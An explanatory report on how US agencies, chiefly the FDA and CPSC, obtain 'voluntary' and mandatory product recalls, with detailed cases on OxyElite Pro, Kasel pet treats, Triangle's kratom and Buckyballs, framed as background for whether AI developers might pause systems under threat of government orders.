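# Voluntary recalls made under threat of a mandatory order, and whether AI pauses would be settled the same way

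## What is a recall, and who can order one?

In a product recall, a company removes a dangerous or unlawful product from sale and takes it back from the people who have it, or repairs, replaces or refunds it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversee recalls of much of the country's food, medicine and household goods. For many of these products, the agencies can order a recall or ask a court to order one, but they seldom do. Most recalls are voluntary, though often the company acts after an agency has pressed it to.

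An AI developer might likewise agree to pause a system, by halting its training, its use inside the company or public access to it, because the government could otherwise force a halt. How likely that is depends partly on how compulsion works in product safety law, where officials and firms have decades of experience with it.

The two agencies define "recall" slightly differently. The FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual*, its staff handbook, quotes the agency's regulation, which defines a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that the FDA considers unlawful and "against which the agency would initiate legal action", such as seizing the goods. If a firm pulls a product over a violation too minor for legal action, or when there is no violation, the FDA calls that a market withdrawal.

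The CPSC's *Product Safety Planning, Reporting, and Recall Handbook* (2021) uses "corrective action plan" for almost any remedy a company adopts, and "recall" only for a plan that includes a public announcement and a remedy offered to buyers. The remedy may be a refund, a replacement, or a repair that leaves the product in the buyer's home.

### What "voluntary" covers

When a company announces a voluntary recall, customers can infer that no binding order was in force, but not who proposed the recall or what the company expected to happen if it refused. The FDA uses "voluntary" in two ways. Its *Product Recalls, Including Removals and Corrections* (2020), a guidance document for industry, counts recalls made at the agency's request as voluntary, while its *Drug recall information for consumers, health care professionals and industry* distinguishes recalls that the agency recommends or requests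 from those a company starts "voluntarily". The broader sense is the usual one, and it covers three quite different situations.

A manufacturer or distributor of an FDA-regulated product may start a recall on its own at any time. The agency then reviews the firm's plan, suggests changes to the wording of its notices and grades the hazard. Under the CPSC's Fast-Track programme, staff skip the preliminary finding that a product is hazardous if the company is willing to recall it quickly. Even these recalls may begin with a legal duty to report. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must tell the CPSC immediately when they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A firm that must report can still decide whether to propose a recall.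 According to CPSC staff, many reports lead to no further action because the staff conclude that the defect is not a substantial hazard.

In other cases the FDA urges a firm to recall a product, either informally or through a formal request. Informally, officials may tell the firm that its product violates the law and recommend that the firm stop distributing the product and recall it. If the firm agrees, the FDA records the recall as firm-initiated. If the firm asks whether the agency is requesting a recall, officials should say it is not.

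The FDA ordinarily reserves a formal recall request for urgent situations in which it has no power to order a recall or thinks an order inappropriate, and staff must first have tried informal discussion. The Associate Commissioner for Regulatory Affairs signs the letter. By then the agency generally has evidence that could support a seizure, an injunction or a warning letter. Staff also draft two public statements in advance, one in case the firm recalls the product and one in case it refuses. The request is not binding, but a firm that refuses can expect the public to hear about it, and the FDA can still go to court.

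The third situation is a recall that a firm agrees to after a formal threat. For food, the law requires the FDA to give the responsible firm an opportunity to stop distribution and recall the product itself before the agency can order it to do either. The FDA does this in a letter called a Notification of Opportunity to Initiate a Voluntary Recall, or notification of opportunity for short.

The FDA's *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* (2015) describes one such letter. In 2013 health officials were investigating an outbreak of liver disease that began in Hawaii. Of 97 patients, 72 reported exposure to products sold as OxyElite Pro, a line of dietary supplements from the Dallas company USPlabs. At least 47 of the 72 were hospitalized, at least three received liver transplants and one died. On 11 October the FDA sent USPlabs a warning letter. It stated that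 OxyElite Pro and another supplement contained a new ingredient, aegeline, for which the company had not supplied the safety evidence required by law. It added that the company could face enforcement action if it did not stop distributing them.

On 6 November the agency sent USPlabs the notification of opportunity. By then its reviewers had read the medical records of 46 patients and found that 27 had taken OxyElite Pro before falling ill, 17 of them with no other supplement. The FDA wrote that if USPlabs did not recall the products, it could order the company to stop distributing them immediately and to notify others in the supply chain. USPlabs recalled the products on 9 November and added another flavour to the recall on 19 November.

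The FDA's account mentions no recall in the 26 days between the two letters. The second letter both referred to an order and presented new medical evidence, so we can't tell from this case whether the company would have acted as quickly without the threat. The word "voluntary" fits this recall only loosely. The FDA never issued an order, but it told Congress that by sending the letter it had exercised its mandatory recall authority for the second time.

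### What each agency regulates

According to the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), the FDA's recall rules cover food, drugs and medical devices for people and animals, as well as cosmetics, biological products such as vaccines, and tobacco. Dietary supplements count as food, so the agency could use its power over food against USPlabs. The FDA also regulates electronic products that emit radiation, under separate rules.

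The CPSC covers about 15,000 types of consumer product used at home, in schools and in recreation, such as toys and exercise machines. It does not cover food, drugs, cosmetics, medical devices, tobacco, firearms, boats, motor vehicles or aircraft.

A third agency, the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), oversees meat, poultry and egg products. It is part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), and its inspectors work inside the plants.

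### The powers to compel

Congress has granted mandatory recall powers product by product, and they differ in who decides and how soon the firm must comply. The table lists the main powers and two large product categories for which no general power exists.

| Product | Legal source | Who decides | Does an order bind before a hearing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food other than infant formula | Section 423 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, added in 2011 | The FDA Commissioner, who cannot delegate the decision | An order to stop distribution does, with a hearing offered within two days. A recall order can come only after that offer |
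| Infant formula | Section 412 of the same act | The FDA, by finding a risk to human health | Yes. The manufacturer must start recalling immediately after the finding |
| Medical devices | Section 518(e) of the same act | The FDA | The procedure is in Part 810 of the FDA's regulations, for use when a firm fails to recall voluntarily |
| Most drugs | No general power | The FDA can pursue seizure or an injunction instead | No recall order exists |
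| Consumer products, by agency order | Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act | The members of the CPSC | No, unless the CPSC has already filed a Section 12 suit |
| Consumer products, through a court | Section 12 of the same act | A federal district judge | The judge may grant temporary relief before final judgment |
| Meat, poultry and egg products | No power | FSIS can detain products instead | No recall order exists |

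Before 2011 the FDA generally had to rely on a company's cooperation, or go to court, to get contaminated food other than infant formula off the market. Section 423 lets the agency order a recall, but only in serious cases. Under the U.S. Code, there must be a reasonable probability both that the food is adulterated (contaminated or containing an unsafe ingredient) or mislabelled in a specified way, and that it will cause serious harm to health or death. The firm must stop distribution before it is heard, but the hearing must take place within two days of the order, which is short by the standards of these laws. Tobacco and cosmetics firms must also stop distribution first, but their hearing may come up to ten days after the order, according to the FDA's manual for tobacco and, for cosmetics, vLex's *Mandatory recall authority*, which reproduces the statute.

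The FDA's manual classes infant formula recalls as "mandated" rather than "ordered". Once the agency determines that an adulterated or misbranded formula presents a risk to human health, the law itself requires the manufacturer to recall it, including from shops. Manufacturers of radiation-emitting electronics have duties even without such a determination. When they learn of a defect, they must notify the FDA and the buyers, and provisions on repair, replacement or refund apply.

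Surprisingly, the FDA cannot order recalls of most drugs. In an answer dated August 2010, it stated that it had no authority to mandate a recall of a human drug, and named seizure and injunction as its stronger tools. That has changed little since. The agency's 2020 guidance lists seven statutes that authorise mandatory recalls, but the only medicines they cover are biological products and controlled substances, whose supply federal law restricts. The FDA has also asked Congress, in budget proposals, to extend the power to all human and animal drugs, which implies that it did not already cover them all.

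The gap for meat is wider. USDA's *Food Safety Enforcement and Inspection Actions and Terminology*, a paper written for school food programmes, states that FSIS has no authority to mandate a recall. *Managing Adulterated or Misbranded Meat, Poultry, and Egg Products*, the directive FSIS staff follow, defines a recall as a firm's voluntary action. If a company refuses, FSIS can still detain the product wherever it is in commerce and ask the Department of Justice to seek its seizure. Its inspectors can also withhold the federal mark of inspection, without which the product cannot lawfully be sold, or stop inspecting the plant, which effectively closes it. A government may therefore have a good deal of leverage over a recall even if it cannot order one.

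The CPSC has two routes for consumer products. One, Section 15, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Substantial product hazards*, applies when a product creates a substantial risk of injury because it breaks a safety rule or has a defect. In judging a defect, the Commission may weigh its pattern, the number of units sold and the severity of the risk. It can order a company to stop distribution, warn the public, and repair, replace or refund the product, but only after an opportunity for a formal hearing. While the case is pending, the Commission can ask a federal court to halt sales for up to thirty days, which the court can extend. Bargaining can continue even after an order, because the company must submit a plan for carrying out the remedy for the Commission's approval.

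Section 12, the U.S. Code's *Imminent hazards* provision, allows the Commission to sue over a product that presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury", and the judge can order a recall, a repair or a refund. Once it has filed the suit, the Commission may also issue its own orders under Section 15 without a prior hearing. If the judge later finds that the product is not an imminent hazard, the Commission must withdraw any stop-distribution or public-notice order it issued without that hearing.

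Another kind of recall is partly voluntary and partly compelled. A firm that settles an FDA lawsuit may sign a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces, and the decree may allow the agency to order recalls later if the firm breaks its terms. Because the firm has already agreed to this power, the FDA does not need its consent for each recall.

Despite these powers, binding orders are rare. By November 2018, nearly eight years after Congress gave the FDA the power to order food recalls, the agency had ordered one, according to Daily Intake, a food-law blog. In two other cases, companies recalled their products voluntarily after the FDA began the process. FDA orders to recall medical devices happen "in rare instances", according to AHRMM (2021), an association of hospital supply managers. *A New Era in CPSC Enforcement* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) reports that the CPSC did not use Section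 12 from 1987 until July 2026. Recalls themselves are common. The FDA publishes a new list of them every week and describes most recalls in the United States as voluntary.

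## How did the FDA come to order its first food recall?

The first food recall the FDA ordered was of kratom, a South-East Asian plant that people take as a powder or in capsules, some of them for pain or to ease opioid withdrawal. On Friday 30 March 2018, the agency sent a letter asking Triangle Pharmanaturals, a supplement company in Las Vegas, to recall kratom products that might contain Salmonella bacteria. Triangle did not, and on Monday 2 April the FDA ordered the recall. Two other companies had received the same kind of letter since Congress gave the FDA the power to order food recalls in 2011, and both had announced a recall within a week.

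### The steps in Section 423

The procedure begins when the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a food is adulterated or mislabelled and that it will cause serious harm. Under *Title 21* of the U.S. Code, mislabelling counts only if it breaks the rules on declaring allergens. Harm to animals counts as well as harm to people, so the power extends to pet food. The evidence may come from the reportable food registry, where food companies notify the agency of dangerous products, or "through any other means".

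The FDA can order a recall without a laboratory test confirming that the food is adulterated. Congress evidently expected some recalls of this kind, because it told the agency to describe any in its annual reports. The agency's case against OxyElite Pro, the USPlabs supplement linked to liver disease in Hawaii, relied heavily on patients' medical records.

The FDA must then send a notification of opportunity to the "responsible party", however urgent the case. The FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* for fiscal 2024 defines this party as the owner, operator or agent who registers the food facility with the agency. The law lets the FDA set the deadline for a reply, with no minimum.

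If the company refuses or lets the deadline pass, the FDA may order it to stop distributing the food immediately and to tell everyone else in the supply chain to stop too. The statute uses "shall" for the offer and "may" for the order, so the agency must make the offer but does not have to issue an order if the company refuses. It can also limit the order to particular regions or markets if that would not compromise public health.

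The FDA must offer an informal hearing within two days, at which the company can dispute the measures in the order to stop distribution and argue that no recall is warranted. If the FDA still concludes that the food must come off the market, it amends that order to require a recall, sets a timetable and demands regular progress reports. If the grounds for the order turn out to be inadequate, the FDA must cancel or change it.

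Under FDA rules, only the Commissioner, who heads the agency, can order a recall or cancel one. The rule does not mention the notification of opportunity, so on a plain reading a more junior official can send it. For alcoholic drinks, the FDA must first give the Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau, the Treasury agency that regulates them, a reasonable chance to get the product off the market under the bureau's own powers.

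In a mandatory recall, the FDA must also make sure that a press release identifies the food, describes the risk and, as far as practicable, helps consumers recognise similar products that are not part of the recall. Within 24 hours of the start of the recall, the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, must have a team in place to coordinate communication among its agencies and with the states.

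A company that ignores the order breaks federal law. The FDA can also impose civil fines and charge the company fees, according to Kaur and Ellison (2018) in *FDA Issues First Mandatory Recall Order*, a commentary for food and drug lawyers. Although the FDA could charge these fees in 2018, it did not charge any under that provision until fiscal 2020.

### Two companies that gave way at the letter

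The first notification of opportunity went to Kasel Associates Industries, a maker of pet treats in Denver. FDA and Colorado inspectors had tested its products in 2012, and every finished treat they tested was positive for Salmonella, according to results the FDA later gave Congress. During an inspection that September, FDA investigators took 87 samples from the plant itself, and 48 were positive. They found more than ten types of the bacterium, which suggested several sources of contamination. They also found pests and a building in general disrepair. The agency had received a few complaints about sick dogs but no reports of human illness.

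That autumn, Kasel recalled specific lots of treats that had tested positive, but left out one product that had also tested positive. It refused to recall everything it had made in the plant between 20 April and 19 September 2012. The company and the agency disagreed about the size of the recall, and the remaining treats stayed on sale through the winter.

On 13 February 2013 FDA inspectors returned and found that Kasel had fixed some of the problems. The agency decided it did not need a seizure or an injunction at that point. But most of the older treats had a two-year shelf life and were still on the market. That day the FDA sent Kasel the notification of opportunity, giving it two business days to say whether it would recall them. On 19 February, after a weekend and a public holiday, Kasel announced a recall of all the treats from the disputed period. The recall covered more than fifty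 products, sold at Target, Petco, Sam's Club and Costco, among others.

Kasel is better evidence than USPlabs that the letter itself can change a company's mind, because USPlabs received new medical evidence along with the threat. The FDA's account of Kasel mentions no new test results between the refusal in the autumn and the letter in February. Other pressures, such as from the retail chains, may have contributed, but the most obvious change was that the agency could now issue an order within days.

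USPlabs, too, had resisted the FDA before giving way. In 2012 the agency acted against sellers of DMAA, a stimulant in sports supplements. Other firms complied, but USPlabs kept selling its products and tried to persuade officials that the ingredient was safe, according to *Las Vegas Kratom Marketer Rolls Dice On FDA's Mandatory Recall Authority* (2018), an article in the trade newsletter The Rose Sheet.

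### Triangle Pharmanaturals

Triangle was less than a year old when the FDA's letter arrived. Nevada's records show that it registered on 5 April 2017.

In early 2018 federal and state officials were investigating an outbreak of Salmonella infections linked to kratom. By March the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had counted 87 cases in 35 states, according to The Hospitalist, a newspaper for hospital doctors. That count was interim, as the outbreak was still going on when the FDA acted against Triangle. Investigators asked 55 of the patients what they had taken before falling ill, and 40 named kratom. The FDA said an unusually high share of patients needed hospital treatment.

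Other kratom companies recalled their products without an order. CSP Daily News, which covers convenience stores, reported that PDX Aromatics of Portland, Oregon, expanded its recall for the second time on 22 March after more of its products tested positive. It also listed Tamarack, a Utah company, among the cooperating firms. NutriZone, a Houston company, announced a recall of four kratom supplements the day before the FDA made the Triangle order public.

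Oregon's Public Health Division collected two samples of Triangle's kratom at Torched Illusions, a store in Tigard, and both tested positive for Salmonella. Four more samples that the FDA collected also tested positive. On 23 March the FDA publicly named Triangle and Pure Distribution, a second firm at the same address, as distributors of the contaminated kratom on sale in Oregon.

According to the FDA's announcement (2018), the company then denied investigators access to its records on the products that might be affected, and its employees would not discuss the test results. Without those records, the agency could not reliably tell which products were affected or where they had gone.

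The formal steps took four days:

- **Friday 30 March.** The FDA sent the notification of opportunity. It warned that if Triangle did not recall its products, the agency could order it to stop distributing them and to notify others in the supply chain.
- **Saturday 31 March.** Triangle had not complied. The FDA ordered it to stop distribution and to tell its suppliers and customers to do the same, and offered it an informal hearing.
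- **Monday 2 April.** Triangle had not asked for a hearing in the time allowed, so the FDA treated it as having given up the right to one. At 2:30 pm Eastern time the agency issued the recall order over the name of the Commissioner, Scott Gottlieb.
- **Tuesday 3 April.** The FDA announced the order and told consumers to throw the products away.

The FDA addressed the order to Triangle's owner care of a law firm in New York and sent a copy to another lawyer in Las Vegas, so the company had lawyers by Easter Monday at the latest. Its silence was therefore probably not just that of a small firm away for the Easter weekend, which began on Good Friday, 30 March. Triangle did not answer questions from The Hospitalist, and The Rose Sheet could not reach it, so its reasons never became public.

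The FDA's *Amended Order* (2018) gave Triangle 24 hours to stop distribution, issue a press release and notify everyone who had received the products. Businesses that had received them were to stop selling them, return their stock to Triangle for destruction, and extend the recall to shops and, where they could, to individual buyers. Within five days of starting the recall, Triangle had to tell the FDA how much it had made and distributed, and supply a list of its customers with phone numbers. It then had to report weekly on how many customers had replied and how much product had been returned.

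The order named three types of capsule, all sold as Raw Form Organics Maeng Da Kratom, but it covered every food product containing powdered kratom that Triangle had made, processed, packed or held. The FDA had only six positive samples, but the legal test requires only a reasonable probability of contamination. The agency later told Congress that some of the positive results came from material still in production, which made a wider problem more likely than a few contaminated bottles would have. Triangle had also kept from investigators the records that might have justified a narrower recall.

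The FDA had not linked Triangle's capsules to any illness. When it announced the order, it noted that the strains in the capsules did not match those in the outbreak. It based the order on the risk to future customers, as Section 423 allows.

The order also depended on the product's legal category. The FDA could use its new recall power because over-the-counter supplements generally count as food rather than drugs (Fortune, 2018). The agency has also long objected to kratom itself, which it says acts on the same brain receptors as morphine and carries a risk of addiction. Gottlieb said the agency was pursuing that concern separately.

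Triangle eventually agreed to comply, but the FDA wrote in a message to state regulators that the company had neither started the recall nor supplied a full list of its products and its distribution records. *Important FDA Information* (2018), from CIFOR, a national council that helps health agencies respond to outbreaks, carries the message under the date 20 April. The FDA asked the states to tell shops to stop selling the kratom and set it aside, to use their own legal powers against any shops that refused, and to encourage distributors to begin recalls without waiting for Triangle.

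The FDA's recall data give an earlier start date, 6 April, which appears in two republished entries, AI Analytics' *FDA recall F-1413-2018* and RegDataLab's *F-1419-2018 Class I Terminated*. The dates are hard to reconcile unless the message was already some days old when CIFOR posted it. Even if the recall began on 6 April, Triangle missed the 24-hour deadline by three days.

Both entries are marked "FDA Mandated" and Class I, the FDA's most serious grade. They list 23 states that received the products. One entry concerns Molecule Kratom, a brand the order had not named, so the order's broad wording brought in more than the three products the agency had identified. That entry gives no quantity, so it is unclear how many bottles the recall covered or how many were returned. The FDA closed the recall on 26 March 2021, almost three years after it began.

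There is less on the public record about what happened to Triangle. The Rose Sheet doubted that the company would survive into a second year. The FDA's report to Congress on the order does not mention a fine, although Triangle had missed the deadline.

### Three uses of the power, or one?

Sources differ on whether the FDA used its food recall power once or three times in this period. Food Safety News' *Food recalls are a changing mix without being mandatory* reports three uses, in 2013, 2014 and 2018. The FDA wrote in its announcement of the Triangle order that this was the third time it had "invoked" its mandatory recall authority and the first time it had ordered a recall.

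The count of three includes every company that received a notification of opportunity (Kasel, USPlabs and Triangle), but only Triangle received an order. The FDA encouraged the wider count by telling Congress that it exercised its recall authority when it sent such a notification. Journalists were counting this way well before the kratom case. Food Safety News' *FDA Reports Only One Use of Mandatory Recall Authority To Date* (2014) treated the Kasel recall as a use of the power, though Kasel had recalled its treats without an order.

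The FDA sent the Kasel letter in February 2013 and the USPlabs letter in November 2013. The federal fiscal year starts in October, so the USPlabs letter appears in the report for fiscal 2014. That is probably how 2014 ended up in a list of calendar years.

Congress asked for separate figures. Each annual report must state how many companies received a notification of opportunity, how many of them did not comply and how many orders the FDA issued. The reports give the following count:

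| Fiscal year | Notifications of opportunity | Recall orders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 to 2013 | 1 | 0 | Kasel recalled its pet treats |
| 2014 | 1 | 0 | USPlabs recalled OxyElite Pro |
| 2015 to 2017 | 0 | 0 | No activity |
| 2018 | 1 | 1 | Triangle did not recall, and the FDA ordered it to |
| 2019 to 2022 | 0 | 0 | No activity |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | No activity |

The FDA reported no activity for fiscal 2015 or 2017. The zero for 2016 follows from the agency's April 2018 statement that Triangle was its third case, since the other two date from 2013. The table counts the Triangle case as one order, as the FDA does, although the agency issued two binding documents, a 31 March order to stop distribution and an amended version of 2 April that required the recall.

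Some mandatory recalls are not in this count because the FDA ordered them under other powers. In 2013 the agency required a recall by Kabco Pharmaceuticals, which made vitamins and supplements for other brands. The Rose Sheet reported that Kabco had violated a consent decree that allowed the FDA to order recalls, so the agency did not use Section 423.

### Has the FDA ordered another food recall since?

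The FDA ordered no food recalls in the years the table covers. It reported no mandatory recall activity for fiscal 2019, and its *Fiscal Year 2020 Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* records none for the following year. Its reports for 2021, 2022 and 2024 (the twelfth report) also record none. The FDA did not send any notifications of opportunity in those years either. These reports do not cover fiscal 2023 or the period after September 2024.

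Some companies have refused to recall food since then. In October 2026 D&M Smoked Fish, which trades as Haifa Smoked Fish, refused to recall cold-smoked sprats made without controls against the bacterium that causes botulism. The FDA warned the public about the fish, according to Food Safety News' *FDA issues warning about cold smoked fish because of botulism risk* (2026). Four days later Food Safety News' *FDA issues another warning against Darwin's pet food* (2026) described a similar refusal by Darwin's Natural Pet Products. One of its cat foods had tested positive for Salmonella, and a customer had complained that two cats fell ill after eating it and one was hospitalized. The FDA warned the public about that food too.

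The annual reports would include refusals like these only if the FDA had sent a notification of opportunity. The agency does not count public warnings it issues without one. A zero in the table therefore means that the FDA did not start the Section 423 procedure that year, though some companies may still have refused to recall their food.

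## Why did the Buckyballs case end in a settlement?

The Consumer Product Safety Commission takes far longer to order a recall than the FDA, which ordered Triangle's kratom recall three days after sending its letter. Unless the CPSC goes to court over an imminent hazard, it has to win a trial before it can order a recall, and the company can then appeal. In July 2012 it began such a case against the company behind Buckyballs, tiny magnetic balls sold to adults as desk toys. Five months later the company dissolved itself, so the CPSC's lawyers tried to make its former chief executive, Craig Zucker, responsible for the recall. They settled in May 2014, with Zucker putting up $375,000 for a recall that could have cost as much as $57 million.

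### How the CPSC reaches an order

A case usually begins when a company reports a possible defect, which it must do or risk a civil penalty. The company can end the case at that stage with a quick recall through the Fast Track programme. In 2014 a company that recalled a product voluntarily could deny that the product was dangerous, which helped if injured customers sued. The CPSC had proposed to stop allowing such denials, and Law360's *Buckyballs Case Shows What An Uncooperative CPSC Can Do* (2014) predicted that more companies would resist if it did. The article is by Cary Silverman, a lawyer who had filed a motion supporting Zucker.

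Outside Fast Track, the agency's compliance staff may make a preliminary determination that the product presents a substantial product hazard and try to agree on a corrective action plan with the company. The determination does not bind the company, but if the talks fail, staff can ask the Commissioners to vote for a lawsuit.

The administrative complaint stays inside the CPSC for years. The agency's staff lawyers, known as Complaint Counsel, argue the case before an administrative law judge, who hears the evidence and issues an initial decision. Either side can appeal to the Commissioners, some of whom may have voted to bring the case. The company normally can't go to federal court until the Commissioners issue a final decision.

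Zen Magnets, a small Colorado company that sold similar magnets, fought the CPSC through all these stages. Most of the dates in the table come from two rulings in that case, *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (Jackson, 2018; Bacharach, 2020).

| Stage | Who decides | Date in the Zen Magnets case |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The Commissioners authorise it | August 2012 |
| Hearing | An administrative law judge | December 2014 |
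| Initial decision | The same judge | 25 March 2016 |
| Appeal inside the agency | The Commissioners | Filed 4 May 2016, decided 26 October 2017 |
| Review in federal court | A district judge | Filed 6 November 2017, decided 12 June 2018 |
| Federal appeal | Three judges of the Tenth Circuit | 4 August 2020 |
| Sales stop | | 21 December 2020 |
| Recall begins | | 17 August 2021 |

Zen was still selling magnets in the last weeks of 2020, more than eight years after the complaint. A complaint does not take a product off the market, so the Commission has to bring a second case in federal court to halt sales while the first is pending.

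The CPSC rarely files administrative complaints. In an April 2013 recall notice, it counted only four in the previous 11 years. The notice is attached to a filing by Zucker's lawyers, Fleder and Jones (2013), *Memorandum in Support of Motion for Determination*. All four complaints may have come within a few months. Law360 describes the Buckyballs complaint as the first in over a decade to seek a mandatory recall, and the CPSC also filed complaints against the magnet sellers Zen Magnets and Star Networks, and against the maker of the Nap Nanny, a recliner for infants.

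### Why Maxfield and Oberton refused

Zucker's company, Maxfield and Oberton, sold Buckyballs and the similar Buckycubes from March 2009. A set held up to 216 magnets, each about 5 millimetres across, and usually cost $25 to $35. By the end of 2012 the company had sold about 2.5 million sets, according to *Statement of Commissioner Adler regarding the Dissenting Opinion on the Consent Agreement* (Adler, 2014), which Robert Adler wrote while he was the CPSC's acting chairman.

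A single swallowed magnet may pass through the body, but two or more can attract each other through the walls of the intestine and pinch the tissue between them until it dies and a hole opens. The symptoms look like those of milder stomach trouble, so doctors may miss the cause until the child needs surgery. Toddlers swallowed loose magnets they found around the house, sometimes on a refrigerator. Older children put them on either side of the tongue or lip to imitate a piercing and swallowed them by accident.

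When the CPSC sued, its staff knew of more than two dozen cases of children and teenagers swallowing high-powered magnets, at least a dozen of them involving Buckyballs. By April 2013 it had 54 reports about Maxfield's products, and 53 of these patients had needed medical treatment. Because those counts included only cases that reached the agency, staff also used emergency room data to estimate total injuries from magnets of this type, arriving at 1,716 across all brands between 2009 and 2011.

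The company had cooperated at first. In May 2010 it voluntarily recalled its sets to relabel them, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *Buckyballs® CEO Files Action Against CPSC* (2013). It put warnings inside and outside the packaging, stopped selling to shops that mainly served children, and opened a website on magnet safety in early 2012. Injuries continued, and CPSC staff concluded that no warning would be enough. Adler later explained that the magnets are separated from the warning once they leave the box, and that a toddler cannot read it anyway.

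Maxfield thought its warnings were sufficient. It argued that the magnets hurt children only when adults left them within reach, and that shops sold more dangerous products, including balloons, button batteries and fireworks, with warning labels. It also had little to gain from cooperating further, because magnet sets were its whole business and a voluntary recall would have closed it down as surely as a mandatory order.

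While the company was refusing, CPSC staff asked its retailers to stop selling the magnets, and about eight large chains did. Such a request carries some weight because retailers have recall duties of their own under the Consumer Product Safety Act. OFW Law's *Court to CPSC*, a critical commentary on the agency's magnet cases, puts the word "asking" in quotation marks. Former Commissioners Nancy Nord, who had voted for the complaint, and Anne Northup, who had voted against it, both objected that the agency should have sought a judge's order to halt sales before approaching retailers.

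Staff issued their preliminary determination on 10 July 2012, after the retailers had begun to drop the product. The Commissioners voted 3 to 1 to sue, and on 25 July staff filed the complaint, seeking a recall with refunds, an end to imports and sales, and publicity about the danger.

Maxfield responded with a public campaign. It published an open letter to President Obama in the Washington Post, sold off its remaining stock under the slogan "Save Our Balls", and asked on its blog whether the CPSC would ban hot dogs or stairs next. In September the agency also proposed a safety standard that would have kept magnet sets like these off the market, regardless of manufacturer. The company dissolved on 27 December 2012.

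### Could the CPSC make Zucker pay?

The dissolution left the CPSC with a case against a company that no longer existed. Maxfield had reportedly set aside $262,000 in a liquidating trust for claims against it, which the agency called "obviously insufficient" for a recall. On 11 February 2013 Complaint Counsel asked the judge, Dean Metry, for permission to add Zucker to the case, as an individual and as the company's chief executive. The Commissioners apparently never voted on this step.

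Meanwhile, the CPSC obtained part of the recall from retailers. On 12 April 2013, six of them, including Barnes & Noble and Bed Bath & Beyond, agreed to recall the Buckyballs and Buckycubes they had sold. The agency announced this as a voluntary recall and said the retailers were taking part because Maxfield had refused.

Zucker's liability depended on the responsible corporate officer doctrine, also known as the Park doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in two prosecutions under the food and drug laws. The defendants were the president of a pharmaceutical company that had shipped adulterated and mislabelled drugs (*United States v. Dotterweich*, 1943) and the president of Acme Markets, a national food chain (*United States v. Park*, 1975). The Court held that an executive could be guilty without knowing about the offence if his position gave him the authority and responsibility to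 deal with it, though his title alone was not enough. It reasoned that consumers can do little to protect themselves from impure food and drugs, whereas executives can find out what the law requires.

The CPSC wanted to use the doctrine to make an executive carry out and pay for a recall. Its lawyers could cite a 1976 decision in which a CPSC hearing officer followed the reasoning of *Park* and *Dotterweich*, but according to Mondaq, the agency had never tried to hold an individual responsible for a company's recall.

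Zucker's lawyers relied mainly on the wording of the Act. Section 15 allows a recall order against a manufacturer, distributor or retailer, and they said Maxfield had been the manufacturer, not Zucker. They argued that Congress had named directors and officers where it wanted to reach them, as in the Act's section on criminal penalties. They also cited *Meyer v. Holley*, a 2003 decision which they read as making officers personally liable only where Congress has said so.

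On 3 May 2013 the judge ruled against Zucker on all these points. In *Order Granting Complaint Counsel's Motion for Leave to File Second Amended Complaints*, Metry (2013) noted that the Act defines a manufacturer as "any person" who makes or imports a product. In 1985 a federal appeals court had held a company president liable under a radiation safety law with a very similar definition. Metry read the section on criminal penalties as a list of punishments that did not settle who could be liable under the rest of the Act. He wrote that *Meyer* was a housing discrimination case and rested on a different legal theory.

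Zucker also objected that no court had used *Park* to compel a former executive to take remedial action. Metry pointed out that courts had extended the doctrine from criminal to civil liability, but that does not fully meet the objection. As Silverman argued in Law360, the doctrine holds an officer responsible for his company's violation of the law, and Maxfield had not broken any law. No rule prohibited the sale of magnet sets in 2012, and the CPSC had made only a preliminary finding that they were hazardous. A company can face a recall order under Section 15 without having done anything illegal, so it is unclear what violation Zucker would have been responsible for.

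The CPSC's best argument was that if officers can never be liable, a company facing a recall can dissolve and leave its customers with nobody to claim from. Metry had this in mind, noting that Maxfield was still a responsible corporation when the case began and chose to dissolve after the complaint.

The ruling only allowed the CPSC to proceed. Once the agency had presented its evidence, Zucker could argue again that he had not done enough to be liable. On 16 May he asked for an immediate appeal to the Commissioners. His lawyers pointed out that the CPSC claimed he was the manufacturer but had not sent him the April announcement of the retailers' recall, although it has to let a manufacturer comment before it issues a press release about the manufacturer's product. Metry refused the request on 19 June.

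On 12 November 2013 Zucker sued the CPSC and its chairman in federal court in Maryland. He claimed that the agency had exceeded its powers under the Act, violated his right to free speech by singling him out for criticising it, and denied him due process. The parties settled before the court ruled, so it never decided whether the agency had retaliated against him.

### The settlement

In March 2014 Metry ruled that the CPSC could not obtain Zucker's personal financial records, such as details of his retirement savings and life insurance. Zucker settled on 30 April, and the Commissioners approved the agreement on 9 May. Under its terms:

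- Zucker paid $375,000 into an escrow account.
- Of this, $100,000 went at once to a recall trust, with $75,000 for publicity and $25,000 for refunds and the trustee's costs. The trust could draw more in steps of $25,000 as it ran low.
- Buyers had six months to claim, although the recall website would stay up for five years.
- After twelve months, whatever remained in escrow went back to Zucker.

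Buyers with proof of purchase could get a full refund for a set of 216 magnets if they returned at least 152 of them, and half if they returned more than 100.

The often-quoted comparison with $57 million exaggerates how small the settlement was, because that estimate assumed that every buyer would return a set for a full refund. The settlement was still very small. After $75,000 for publicity, at most $300,000 remained for refunds. At $30 a set, that would have paid for 10,000 of the 2.5 million sets, or 0.4 per cent, before any of the trustee's costs.

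The vote was 2 to 1, with Adler against. He objected that the website would advertise a recall for years after refunds had ended. He also saw no reason to return money to Zucker when it could pay for warnings to parents, and he expected other companies to cite the deal whenever the CPSC asked them for more. But he admitted he had no evidence that staff could have got a larger sum.

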